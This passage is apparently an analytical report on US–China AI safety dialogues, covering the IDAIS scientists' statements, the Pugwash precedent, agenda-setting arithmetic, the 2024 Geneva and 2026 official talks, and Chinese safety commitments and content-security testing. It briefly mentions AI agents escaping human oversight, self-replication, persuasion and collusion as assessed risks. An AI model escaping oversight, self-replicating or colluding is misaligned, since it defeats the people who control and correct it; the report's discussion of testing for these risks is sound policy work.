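The case for a narrow scope rests mostly on this last source. It includes no example of a past dialogue in which a short agenda led to deeper discussion, although the point is close to common sense. There was slightly more support for technical sessions. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought the technical discussions had particularly interested the participants, most of whom were scientists, and had made them more engaged in the whole conference. The best evidence cited for setting politics aside was Pugwash.

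### What Pugwash set aside

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn the world about nuclear weapons, "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed". Two years later about thirty scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the conferences that followed took the village's name. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels presented IDAIS as a similar exchange for the age of AI. He was not a neutral observer, because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which had just hosted the Venice dialogue.

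The Pugwash organisers believed that being scientists allowed participants to set aside their national, political and ideological loyalties, at least for a time. The historians Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, whose account Guest and colleagues rely on, found that participants could not do this at the conference table. The belief was still useful because it encouraged the scientists to feel some loyalty to one another as well as to their countries, which may have preserved goodwill when relations between the blocs were bad.

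Guest and colleagues say the Pugwash conferences contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Gardels adds the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and notes that Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is hard to know which of these treaties would have failed without the scientists, because governments also had their own reasons for signing them.

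The Pugwash conferences were accused of bias even though they kept to arms control. Some critics thought Pugwash too friendly to communism and others too hostile, and groups on both sides avoided its ideas. It lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman Americans regarded as biased towards communism. President Johnson's administration kept its distance because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Guest and colleagues concluded that organisers should find non-partisan funding and invite people with varied views of the other countries.

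Something similar has happened with AI. Pekingnology reported that US Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, to discuss AI safety as a shared global risk. Both have signed IDAIS statements. Parts of the American media and political establishment criticised the invitation and the idea that AI safety was more than another part of the competition with China. The subject was about as narrow as IDAIS's, but critics objected to both the subject and the guests.

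Pugwash is also an imperfect model for leaving politics out of AI dialogues. Its scientists set aside the merits of communism and capitalism, which were separate from what they had come to discuss. An American and a Soviet physicist could agree on the effects of a nuclear test without any view on who should run a newspaper. But the IDAIS scientists have set aside political content, which the Chinese government regards as part of AI safety. Pugwash is some evidence that people with opposed loyalties can do useful work together, but much weaker evidence that they can separate catastrophic AI risk from political content.

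### Topics that give nothing away

Researchers who advise organisers have also recommended topics for reasons unrelated to ideology. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that scientists could discuss without leaking sensitive information. They worried that a participant might help a rival country build AI with more offensive or dual-use capabilities (those with both harmful and beneficial uses), or might reveal how capable their own country's systems were when their government wanted this kept secret.

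Safety research can cause the first kind of leak. Many developers train a model with human feedback, where people rate its answers so that it learns to give better ones. This makes the model easier to steer and therefore more useful to anyone who has it, including a hostile army. Guest and Williams preferred research that makes AI safer without making it much more useful, such as work on how AI systems interact, how to stop them from seeking power, and how to detect unusual behaviour.

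Similarly, they thought it safer to share methods for testing whether a model can escape human oversight than methods for testing whether it can help with a bioweapon. Testers often have to push a model to show its most dangerous abilities, so sharing a good bioweapon test may also reveal how to bring out that ability. A rival would find it hard to turn a model that can escape oversight against another country, since the rival could not control it either.

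Red lines were judged safe to discuss, and so were comparisons of national regulations, "even if the ideological objectives are very different". By this standard, political content should be among the safer topics. A Chinese scientist can explain the two refusal banks in the public content-security standard without revealing anything about how to build a powerful model. Fear of leaks therefore cannot explain why IDAIS left the subject out.

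Guest and Williams came close to the dispute over political content when they discussed ways to prevent misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. They pointed out that Americans and Chinese sometimes have "dramatically different views" of what misuse is. Few Americans, for example, would call it misuse to get a chatbot to contradict core socialist values. They advised participants to consider, before sharing a technique, what kinds of "misuse" it would be used to prevent.

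This passage is the closest the advice to organisers comes to citing political content as a reason for caution. The authors thanked Heide, among others, for discussion and input, though that does not mean Heide agreed with the passage. The passage is also a warning about handing over tools, and scientists who heeded it would have to discuss political content before exchanging filters.

### Looking for common ground

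Another way to choose topics is to find out where the two countries already agree. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy documents and company governance documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. The researchers read them in the original languages, sorted their contents into categories of risk and of governance, and judged how much the two countries overlapped in each.

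They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including worries about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms, the value of involving many kinds of people in governance, and the use of AI itself to improve safety. From this they drew four recommendations:

- The two governments should discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should explore common technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
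- Industry groups should involve Chinese companies in talks, particularly on content provenance, which means showing where a piece of text, sound or video came from and whether AI made it.
- Track II dialogues should include new approaches to safety and governance on which the two sides might share some ground.

Content provenance is the closest of these to content security. A "made by AI" label can be accurate whatever the video's politics, so companies can agree on how to attach one without agreeing on which videos people should be allowed to see.

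Siddiqui and colleagues also openly applied a political filter. They set aside topics that people would consider "too sensitive" or that were linked to existing tensions between the two countries. Nothing in the 2023 guide states such an exclusion as clearly. But because the researchers applied the filter themselves, the absence of a sensitive subject from their recommendations doesn't show that the two sides would be unable to discuss it.

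The comparison of documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* showed how difficult it is to separate political content from physical danger. The paper noted that chemical hazards can come under content security in China, and that Chinese safety tests have centred on politically sensitive content. Two documents may count as common ground because both call for safety testing, even though the testers would ask a model quite different questions. The comparison is also limited because documents record what governments and companies were willing to publish, which may be more or less than their experts would accept in a private meeting.

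### The arithmetic of dropping an issue

Bargaining theory helps explain when leaving a subject out is wise. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators can choose, like the terms of a deal. Adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

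Two examples with invented numbers show both effects. A Western and a Chinese delegation score each possible deal, and no deal counts as zero. In the first, they consider joint tests for weapons uplift, the extra help an AI system gives someone making weapons of mass destruction. The tests are worth 4 points to each side. If they also have to agree on a rule for political content, the side whose wording prevails gains 3 points and the other loses 12.

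| On the agenda | Western score | Chinese score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests and a content rule in Chinese wording | 4 − 12 = −8 | 4 + 3 = 7 | The Western side refuses |
| Weapons tests and a content rule in Western wording | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 − 12 = −8 | The Chinese side refuses |
| Weapons tests only | 4 | 4 | Both accept |

With both issues on the agenda, every deal leaves one side worse off than no deal. The winner cannot compensate the loser, because the two scores add up to −1, so the loser loses more than the winner gains. If the delegations drop the content rule, each gains 4 points.

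In the second example, the Chinese side wants access to Western filters for blocking dangerous requests. It gains 5 points if it gets them, but the Western side loses 3 by sharing them, partly because the filters might help censors. The Western side wants a promise that nobody will use the filters on political speech. It gains 5 points from that promise, and the Chinese side loses 2 by making it.

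| On the agenda | Western score | Chinese score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing filters only | −3 | 5 | The Western side refuses |
| The promise only | 5 | −2 | The Chinese side refuses |
| Both | −3 + 5 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Both accept |

Here the political issue makes the deal possible. If the organisers rule it out as too sensitive, the Western side has no reason to share its filters, and both sides lose a deal they would have accepted.

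The second result depends heavily on how much the Chinese side dislikes the promise. If the promise took away 6 points for that side instead of 2, the whole package would be worth −1 to it and there would be no trade to lose. The larger number may be more realistic, given how much political content matters in China's filing system. The Western side would also need a way to check that the Chinese side was keeping the promise.

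The first example is probably closer to IDAIS. Scientists cannot make concessions on a government's behalf, and Guest and colleagues wanted participants to look for the truth together instead of negotiating. A joint statement still involves a kind of bargain, because each person must accept the whole text or decline to sign. One unacceptable sentence can stop a scientist from signing, and there is little to offer in exchange for accepting it. The second example better fits governments, or laboratories with tools to share.

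Sebenius also showed that a change to the agenda can benefit one side and harm the other. Leaving out content security spares the Chinese government some criticism. The United States has awkward subjects of its own, such as its limits on exporting to China the equipment used to make advanced chips. Guest and Williams were unsure whether putting those on a Track II agenda would be productive.

The tables are based on the assumption that each issue has its own score. Sebenius warned that unforeseen connections between issues can upset such calculations. For example, if the same filter can block both weapons advice and political criticism, an agreement about weapons can still affect political content that the delegations left off the agenda.

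### How strong is the inference about content?

Kimmel, a former American diplomat with long experience of official talks, has openly argued for leaving out political content. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel wrote in September 2026 that on subjects such as censorship "the two sides will never agree", and advised Washington to deal with those subjects in other ways and use the talks for risks that threaten both countries. This was advice to governments, written almost three years after the first IDAIS meeting, so it cannot show what the IDAIS organisers were thinking.

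Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had taken part in US–China dialogues, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The officials gave only nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the scores for feasibility and value, the leading topics were weapons threats, controls on biological risk, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The respondents came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide, but it suggests that people with experience of such talks would choose an agenda much like IDAIS's because they thought it could work.

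A narrow agenda may protect talks less than its supporters hope. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change as well as military dialogues. The climate talks were limited to a shared global problem unrelated to the visit.

The best reason to doubt that disputes over political content shaped the IDAIS agenda is that the scientists also left out subjects, such as unemployment, that require no position on the Communist Party. People who worry most about extreme risks tend to write about those risks, even when they have no need to keep Chinese participants comfortable. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published in May 2023 and signed mostly by people in Western countries, does not mention political content either.

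The organisers' silence about content disputes doesn't show whether they deliberately excluded censorship from the agenda or never thought of including it, because they would be silent in either case. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to keep confidential who had said what, so the public might never hear of an argument over a draft. A Chinese scientist would also find it difficult to say publicly that censorship was too sensitive to discuss, since saying so would itself be a comment on censorship.

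Participants may also avoid political subjects without anyone deciding that they should. Brian Tse, who signed the Shanghai statement, and his interviewer had no agenda to keep to in *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Tse argued that recent Chinese policy shows that the government does not view AI "simply as a content control issue". When the host asked about the layers of control over what Chinese users can see and share, Tse agreed that there were several and gave a rule on medical chatbots as an example, so the conversation moved from censorship to medicine within a few sentences. The host then mentioned the political questions that Americans like to ask Chinese models but named none of them, explaining that this was out of consideration for Tse's position in China.

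Disputes over content help explain why the agenda would be hard to widen now, but they are a weaker explanation of why it was narrow to begin with. They may have had the most influence on smaller choices, such as dropping the Oxford statement's mention of "compelling misinformation" from the later texts. A draft of a later text that still contained the phrase, or a signatory's account of why it was removed, would be much better evidence than anything the organisers have published.

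## Has a narrow agenda achieved more than a wide one?

Private experts from China and the United States have produced joint texts with narrow agendas and with wide ones. The two governments made their main commitments on AI at leaders' meetings that also dealt with Taiwan, trade and wars, so it is hard to argue that a narrow dialogue achieves more. There is better support for a limited kind of bracketing, in which negotiators keep one dispute out of one agreement and still argue about it elsewhere.

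The usual argument for a narrow agenda compares IDAIS with the government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the two differ in more than their agendas. The officials in Geneva exchanged complaints and never held a second round, while the scientists at IDAIS have met five times and signed a statement each time. Unlike the officials, the scientists were not speaking for their states, so they might have found it easier to agree whatever they discussed. Three other cases help to separate the effect of the agenda from the effect of who took part.

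| Talks | Participants | Agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials | AI risks, and each side's complaints about the other | Separate accounts, no joint text, no second round |
| Digital economy Track II | Private experts | The digital economy, including trade and chips | A consensus document in 2025 |
| IDAIS | Mostly scientists | Catastrophic risk | Five joint statements |
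| Brookings–Tsinghua | Private experts | AI and national security | Ten rounds by July 2024, and a possible part in a statement on nuclear weapons |
| Official talks of 2026 | Senior officials and leaders | AI risk, as one item in much wider talks | A regular dialogue, a planned channel for AI incidents, an understanding on military AI |

None of these cases directly tests leaving out political content, because no participants announced that they had discussed any. The cases show only what happened when participants included or left out other disputes, mainly the one over US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

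### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

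Afterwards, both governments called the talks constructive in separate accounts, but the White House added that the Americans had raised concerns about the "misuse of AI", including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China in the field of AI.

The White House did not say what kind of misuse it meant, which could include cyberattacks, the surveillance of minorities, propaganda or all three. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the filing system for chatbots, sent officials to Geneva who could have discussed content security, but neither government said that they did.

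The complaints may have harmed the talks, but they did not end them immediately. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese government still spoke of holding a second round at a suitable time. That round never happened. Neither government has publicly given a conclusive explanation, and there are several possible reasons besides the agenda.

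The delegations were poorly matched. The Americans sent technology specialists, while a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led the Chinese side. This suggests that the Chinese government saw the meeting as part of the wider relationship. If so, a protest about chips was to be expected.

The wider relationship was also going badly. On the day of the Geneva meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including electric cars and semiconductors. In July, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. After the American election, a new president took office in January 2025 with different officials and no obligation to continue Biden's project. In those circumstances, even a meeting confined to engineered viruses might not have led to a second.

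### Experts who discussed chips

The National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York, runs a Track II dialogue on the digital economy. It is a fairer comparison with IDAIS than the Geneva talks are, because its participants, like those in IDAIS, are private individuals. The dialogue's 2025 consensus covers trade and chips, the subject of the Chinese protest in Geneva. Private experts can evidently agree on a text about one of their countries' most bitter disputes, so a wide agenda does not by itself prevent a joint statement.

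However, a dialogue on the digital economy naturally covers chips and trade, and its participants presumably come to discuss them. A virologist or computer scientist at an IDAIS meeting might have much less to contribute on export licences. The example therefore doesn't show that IDAIS could add chips, let alone censorship, without losing signatories.

Agreeing on a text is also easier than changing a policy. The US government tightened its limits on chips again in November 2026, a year after the consensus. Similarly, Washington and Beijing have not adopted the IDAIS scientists' red lines as joint policy.

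The National Committee has the attention of officials. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, chose the committee as the audience for a speech on AI and China on 10 November 2026. That is a sign of the organisation's standing, but not evidence that Bessent took anything from its Track II dialogue.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

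On 16 November 2024 in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the most specific commitment on AI that the two leaders had made together.

Among the unofficial channels, the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is the most likely to have helped. It had covered AI and national security for about five years, and its participants had discussed the military uses of AI long before the leaders took up the subject. It also included people who knew how their governments worked. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who later signed IDAIS statements, was the leading figure on the Tsinghua side.

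This makes influence plausible, but it shows only that there was an opportunity for it. American officials already supported keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions and did not need a Track II dialogue to suggest it. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitments that the United States, Britain and France had made on the same point.

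The dialogue may have helped less visibly, for example by persuading people close to the Chinese government that the American proposal was not a trap. A memo from the time or the recollections of a Chinese official who took part in the decision could show this. Without such evidence, the public record shows only that the experts discussed the subject before the leaders agreed on it.

The Geneva talks have a better documented claim to some credit for the leaders' agreement on AI risks at Lima. In its account of the Lima meeting, the White House said the agreement built on a "candid and constructive dialogue" about AI and on each country's support for the other's AI resolution at the United Nations. Some of this was diplomatic courtesy, but it is still an official acknowledgement, and it makes the Geneva talks look less like a failure.

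The Lima meeting had a very wide agenda. Xi also warned the United States not to challenge China over Taiwan, democracy or human rights. The two leaders agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons without settling those disputes or leaving them out of the discussion.

The commitment also concerned how governments use AI in their own armed forces, which the IDAIS statements leave out. Guest and colleagues warn against dwelling on military uses, which may be good advice for a meeting of AI researchers. But the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was narrow in a different way from IDAIS, because it kept to a few subjects that were central to the rivalry between the two states.

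### The official talks of 2026

Government talks on AI resumed only under President Trump. When Trump and Xi agreed on a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent described the aim as keeping the most powerful models from non-state actors. This aim was narrower than the one in Geneva, and neither government had to accuse the other of anything to pursue it.

Chow reported in July that some former American officials also expected the talks to benefit Washington by giving it insight into China's advances and weaknesses in AI. Talks can provide this insight even if they end without an agreement, though Chinese officials who know of the expectation have a reason to reveal less.

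Officials made progress on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal did not cover the export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The negotiators thus set aside the dispute that had divided the two sides in Geneva.

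The meeting around the proposal had a wide agenda. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held the dialogue as part of their eighth round of economic and trade consultations. Those consultations also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Four days later Trump and Xi met at the White House. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi proposed continuing the AI dialogue and restated China's position on Taiwan, and the two leaders also discussed Ukraine, the Middle East and the Korean peninsula.

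In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. But late that night the White House published a fact sheet that reported more progress. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.

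The Chinese government confirmed both points the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout. Both governments announced the dialogue despite this disagreement.

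The announcements left the practical details open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In early October Bessent was still preparing to propose a procedure. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, that the two sides had had very little time in September and planned to discuss specific questions in November. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, put the definition of a "major risk" first among those questions.

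### Where the official talks stand in December 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the AI dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The most definite result concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. For example, a commander who approves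 a list of targets drawn up by an AI system is "involved" in some sense. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This was still a small shift, because in September he had been reluctant to add any. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reported the interview, also quoted Trump as opposing strong regulation of AI.

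It is not clear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue they had planned for November. The leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised "next exchange", which is how the South Korean news agency Yonhap had read the White House's wording in September. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was already proposing a next topic for the talks in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

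As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel, but have not published rules for using it. They also have an understanding on military AI, which is publicly known mainly from Bessent's description. This is more than the Geneva talks produced in 2024. It is less detailed than any of the IDAIS statements, but the people who agreed to it, unlike the scientists, can order their governments to act.

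### What else changed after Geneva

The official US–China talks of 2024 and 2026 offer the best comparison for testing whether setting political issues aside helps. Chips came up in the AI talks in 2024, but negotiators kept them out of the AI proposal in 2026, and the second attempt went better.

The dispute over chips continued in between. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

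A wide agenda may have helped make this possible. Chinese officials could complain about chips in the trade consultations, so they had less need to do so in the AI part of the meeting. In Geneva, AI was the whole subject, and a Chinese diplomat who let the restrictions pass without protest might have seemed to accept them. This is an inference from how the meetings were organised, and no negotiator has confirmed it. If it is right, a narrow item works best inside a wide meeting, an option a small scientific dialogue doesn't have.

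But the agenda was only one of several differences between 2024 and 2026, and any of the others might explain the result.

Relations were better in 2026. The two countries had a trade truce, and their leaders had met three times in person by the end of November, with a fourth meeting planned. Both governments wanted successes to announce. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they had also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Progress in several sensitive fields at once suggests that the progress on AI came more from better relations than from the design of the AI talks.

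The negotiators were also more senior. Chhabra, Center and Yang could exchange views and report back, whereas Bessent and He put a proposal to their presidents within days.

AI systems had also become much more capable. According to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026), Bessent attributed the progress partly to Chinese leaders suddenly realising that their country's own open-source models posed a greater threat than they had thought. Bessent had an interest in saying that China was the side that had changed its mind, but his explanation is believable, because people who want to attack Chinese targets can also download open-source models. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) listed AI agents that escape control among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common view, though that danger was still largely hypothetical in May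 2024.

Separating these causes would require a case in which relations were good, the negotiators were senior and the models were powerful, but the two sides argued over chips in the AI talks themselves. There has been no such case. Leaving political disputes out of the talks may have helped open the channel, but the evidence fits equally well with the channel opening anyway.

### Did the scientists influence the officials?

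The official agenda of 2026 resembles the IDAIS statement from London. In April the scientists warned about non-state actors with powerful models and asked the leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, to exchange information about threats. In May Bessent cited non-state actors as the reason for talks, and in September the governments agreed on a channel for incidents.

The timing is consistent with IDAIS having influenced the governments' dialogue, but the resemblance is weak evidence because many people were worried about the same thing at once. The scientists had based their warning on what the newest models could do, which both governments could observe without their help. Neither government credited IDAIS when it announced the dialogue, and nothing in the IDAIS statements corresponds to the military understanding.

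There are signs that people in or close to the official talks listen to unofficial experts. Yuyuan Tantian said it had interviewed core participants in the US–China Track II dialogues for its article on the November agenda. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Brookings experts were discussing practical next steps in early October. In both cases, though, the experts were commenting on a process that the governments had already begun. Their advice may have shaped what came after September, but it can't explain the decision to talk.

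The evidence would be stronger if an official recalled using an IDAIS text, or if a phrase from one appeared in a government draft and had no other likely source. Scientists who advise their governments privately may well have had this kind of influence, but it is difficult to prove because Track II dialogues depend on confidentiality.

### Effects inside China

The effects of IDAIS are easier to trace within China, where the people and institutions that took part are also the ones it may have influenced. But this overlap also makes it hard to credit IDAIS with their later work, because someone who was already worried about AI might have joined IDAIS and might have done the same work without it.

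The China AI Safety and Development Association is the clearest example. Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes launched it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Its founders included IDAIS participants such as Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan. Five months earlier, the Venice signatories had asked for national safety authorities that could meet in an international body, but China then had no single organisation to represent it in such a body.

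The overlap in people is evidence that the dialogue and the association are connected, but it is much less clear which way the influence ran. Fu Ying was discussing AI and security with Americans at Brookings years before the first IDAIS meeting, so IDAIS cannot have been the source of her concern. Britain announced its AI safety institute in November 2023, other countries followed, and in November 2024 an international network of such institutes held its first meeting with ten members, not including China. A Chinese expert could have concluded from this alone that China needed a counterpart.

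IDAIS may have contributed contacts. By February 2025 the Chinese founders had attended three meetings with Bengio, Russell and other leading foreign researchers, and some had signed several texts with them. Those contacts would benefit an association whose purpose is partly to represent China abroad. It is therefore more credible that the dialogues made the association easier to build than that they caused it.

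The risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025 is closer to the content of the statements. Its red lines cover every subject of the five Beijing red lines except power seeking. The Beijing signatories had called for rigorous tests but had not designed any, and the laboratory put that call into practice by testing leading models.

The Shanghai dialogue cannot have inspired the framework, even though the laboratory co-hosted it, because the two appeared at almost the same time and preparing tests on 18 models takes longer than a few days. The Beijing statement, from 16 months earlier, is a more plausible source. But the laboratory could also have taken the basic design from Western developers, which began publishing frameworks with danger thresholds in 2023, or from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies including Zhipu promised to set such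 thresholds for severe risks. The framework also included persuasion and collusion, which are not among the Beijing red lines, so the laboratory was not simply carrying out the scientists' list.

Chinese researchers have also tested models against the self-replication red line. Their use of that term suggests that they knew about the debate the Beijing scientists had contributed to, but it does not suggest that the statement prompted their work.

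In each of these examples, the participants founded an association, wrote a voluntary framework or ran an experiment, none of which needed the Cyberspace Administration's approval. The rules a company must meet before launching a chatbot moved away from the scientists' concerns. Two months after the Beijing dialogue, the national standard dropped TC260's passage on long-term risks, though a voluntary framework later covered some of them. The mandatory rules, which are the part of Chinese AI safety most concerned with political content, show no sign of the scientists' influence.

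## Do the Chinese and Western signatories mean the same thing by safety?

The signatories probably mean the same thing by most of the dangers they have listed, but Chinese institutions use the word "safety" for much more than those dangers. A Chinese and a Western scientist who sign a sentence about engineered viruses are worried about the same viruses. But when a Chinese company promises "AI safety", it may mean controlling political content, limiting dangerous capabilities or both.

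Most of the evidence on what Chinese institutions mean by "safety" comes from companies and officials. The scientists who sign IDAIS statements are a different group, though some run such companies or advise such officials.

### A pledge by seventeen companies

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a set of "AI Safety Commitments". The pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance, a trade association with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body of the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists six promises: to fund dedicated safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data, secure software and hardware, accept outside oversight, and research the safety of frontier AI, particularly agents and robots.

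Some Western observers saw this as a sign that Chinese and Western developers were coming to agree. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found "a surprising consensus" among leading developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." In a summer 2025 article for the China Media Project, Colville quoted both and argued that they were reading their own meaning into a Chinese phrase.

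Colville's main evidence was an overlap in authorship. Ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the national content standard, which lists 31 risks. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, had contributed to the standard too. It had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they made their pledge in December.

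Both documents also cover adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The pledge commits its signatories to this testing, and the standard lists what Chinese regulators want from it, with socialist core values first. The sample questions Colville found go further than the standard, treating academic research and public art as possible forms of terrorism and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible threat to national security.

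Colville's reading is plausible because the companies promised procedures but said little about which dangers the procedures were for. A company could keep its promise of rigorous testing by questioning its model extensively about separatism and never about nerve gas. Only three Chinese companies signed the Seoul summit commitments of May 2024, which leave less room for this because they put more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks.

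But the overlap of ten companies is weaker evidence than it appears. Any company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass the filing, so it has a commercial reason to help write the test, regardless of its views on pathogens. CAICT's follow-up also suggests a wider meaning of safety. CAICT asked the companies to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies are about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and neither covers loyalty to a ruling party.

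The companies' replies to CAICT would be better evidence than the wording of the pledge. If most of the replies described tests for political content, Colville would be right about what the companies had promised.

Colville thought scientists on both sides were right to discuss catastrophic risk, but warned that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, however sincere they are. Colville also cautioned Western readers against assuming that both sides define safety the same way.

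### What a few chatbot answers can show

Colville's other evidence was the small test of three chatbots, Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1-0528. All three received the prompt "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" Only Qwen3 named any, but it still praised appreciation of Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". The question about Taiwan's democratisation came from the sample test set, and Colville reported only Zhipu's answer to it.

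These answers are believable mainly because the content standard rewards this behaviour, and the test adds only a little evidence. Colville published one answer per model to the Uyghur question, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives an official-sounding answer in a single attempt, the usual 95% confidence interval for how often it would do so runs from about 2.5% to 100%. A researcher could narrow that range by asking each question a hundred times, in both Chinese and English and with small changes of wording. The researcher would also need to test some Western models to show how much of the evasion is specific to China.

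Colville put the question to DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. This suggests that the political line is part of the model and doesn't come from a filter on DeepSeek's website, but it isn't proof, because such services can pass a question on to the developer's servers.

More importantly, Colville didn't ask about weapons or cyberattacks. A model can follow the Party line on Taiwan and also refuse to help make a nerve agent. To find out whether content security has displaced catastrophic risk as a concern, a tester would have to ask the same models both kinds of question.

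Some Chinese institutions already test AI models for both political content and dangerous capabilities. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that testing by CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI covered output that the government considers harmful to the national image, and whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. They warned that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

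### Catastrophic risk in official Chinese texts

The main reply to Colville is that Chinese institutions have added catastrophic risk to what they mean by safety. Sheehan (2024) made this case a year earlier in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, but noted that the concerns remained "tied up in geopolitical competition and technological advancement". Later documents have strengthened the case.

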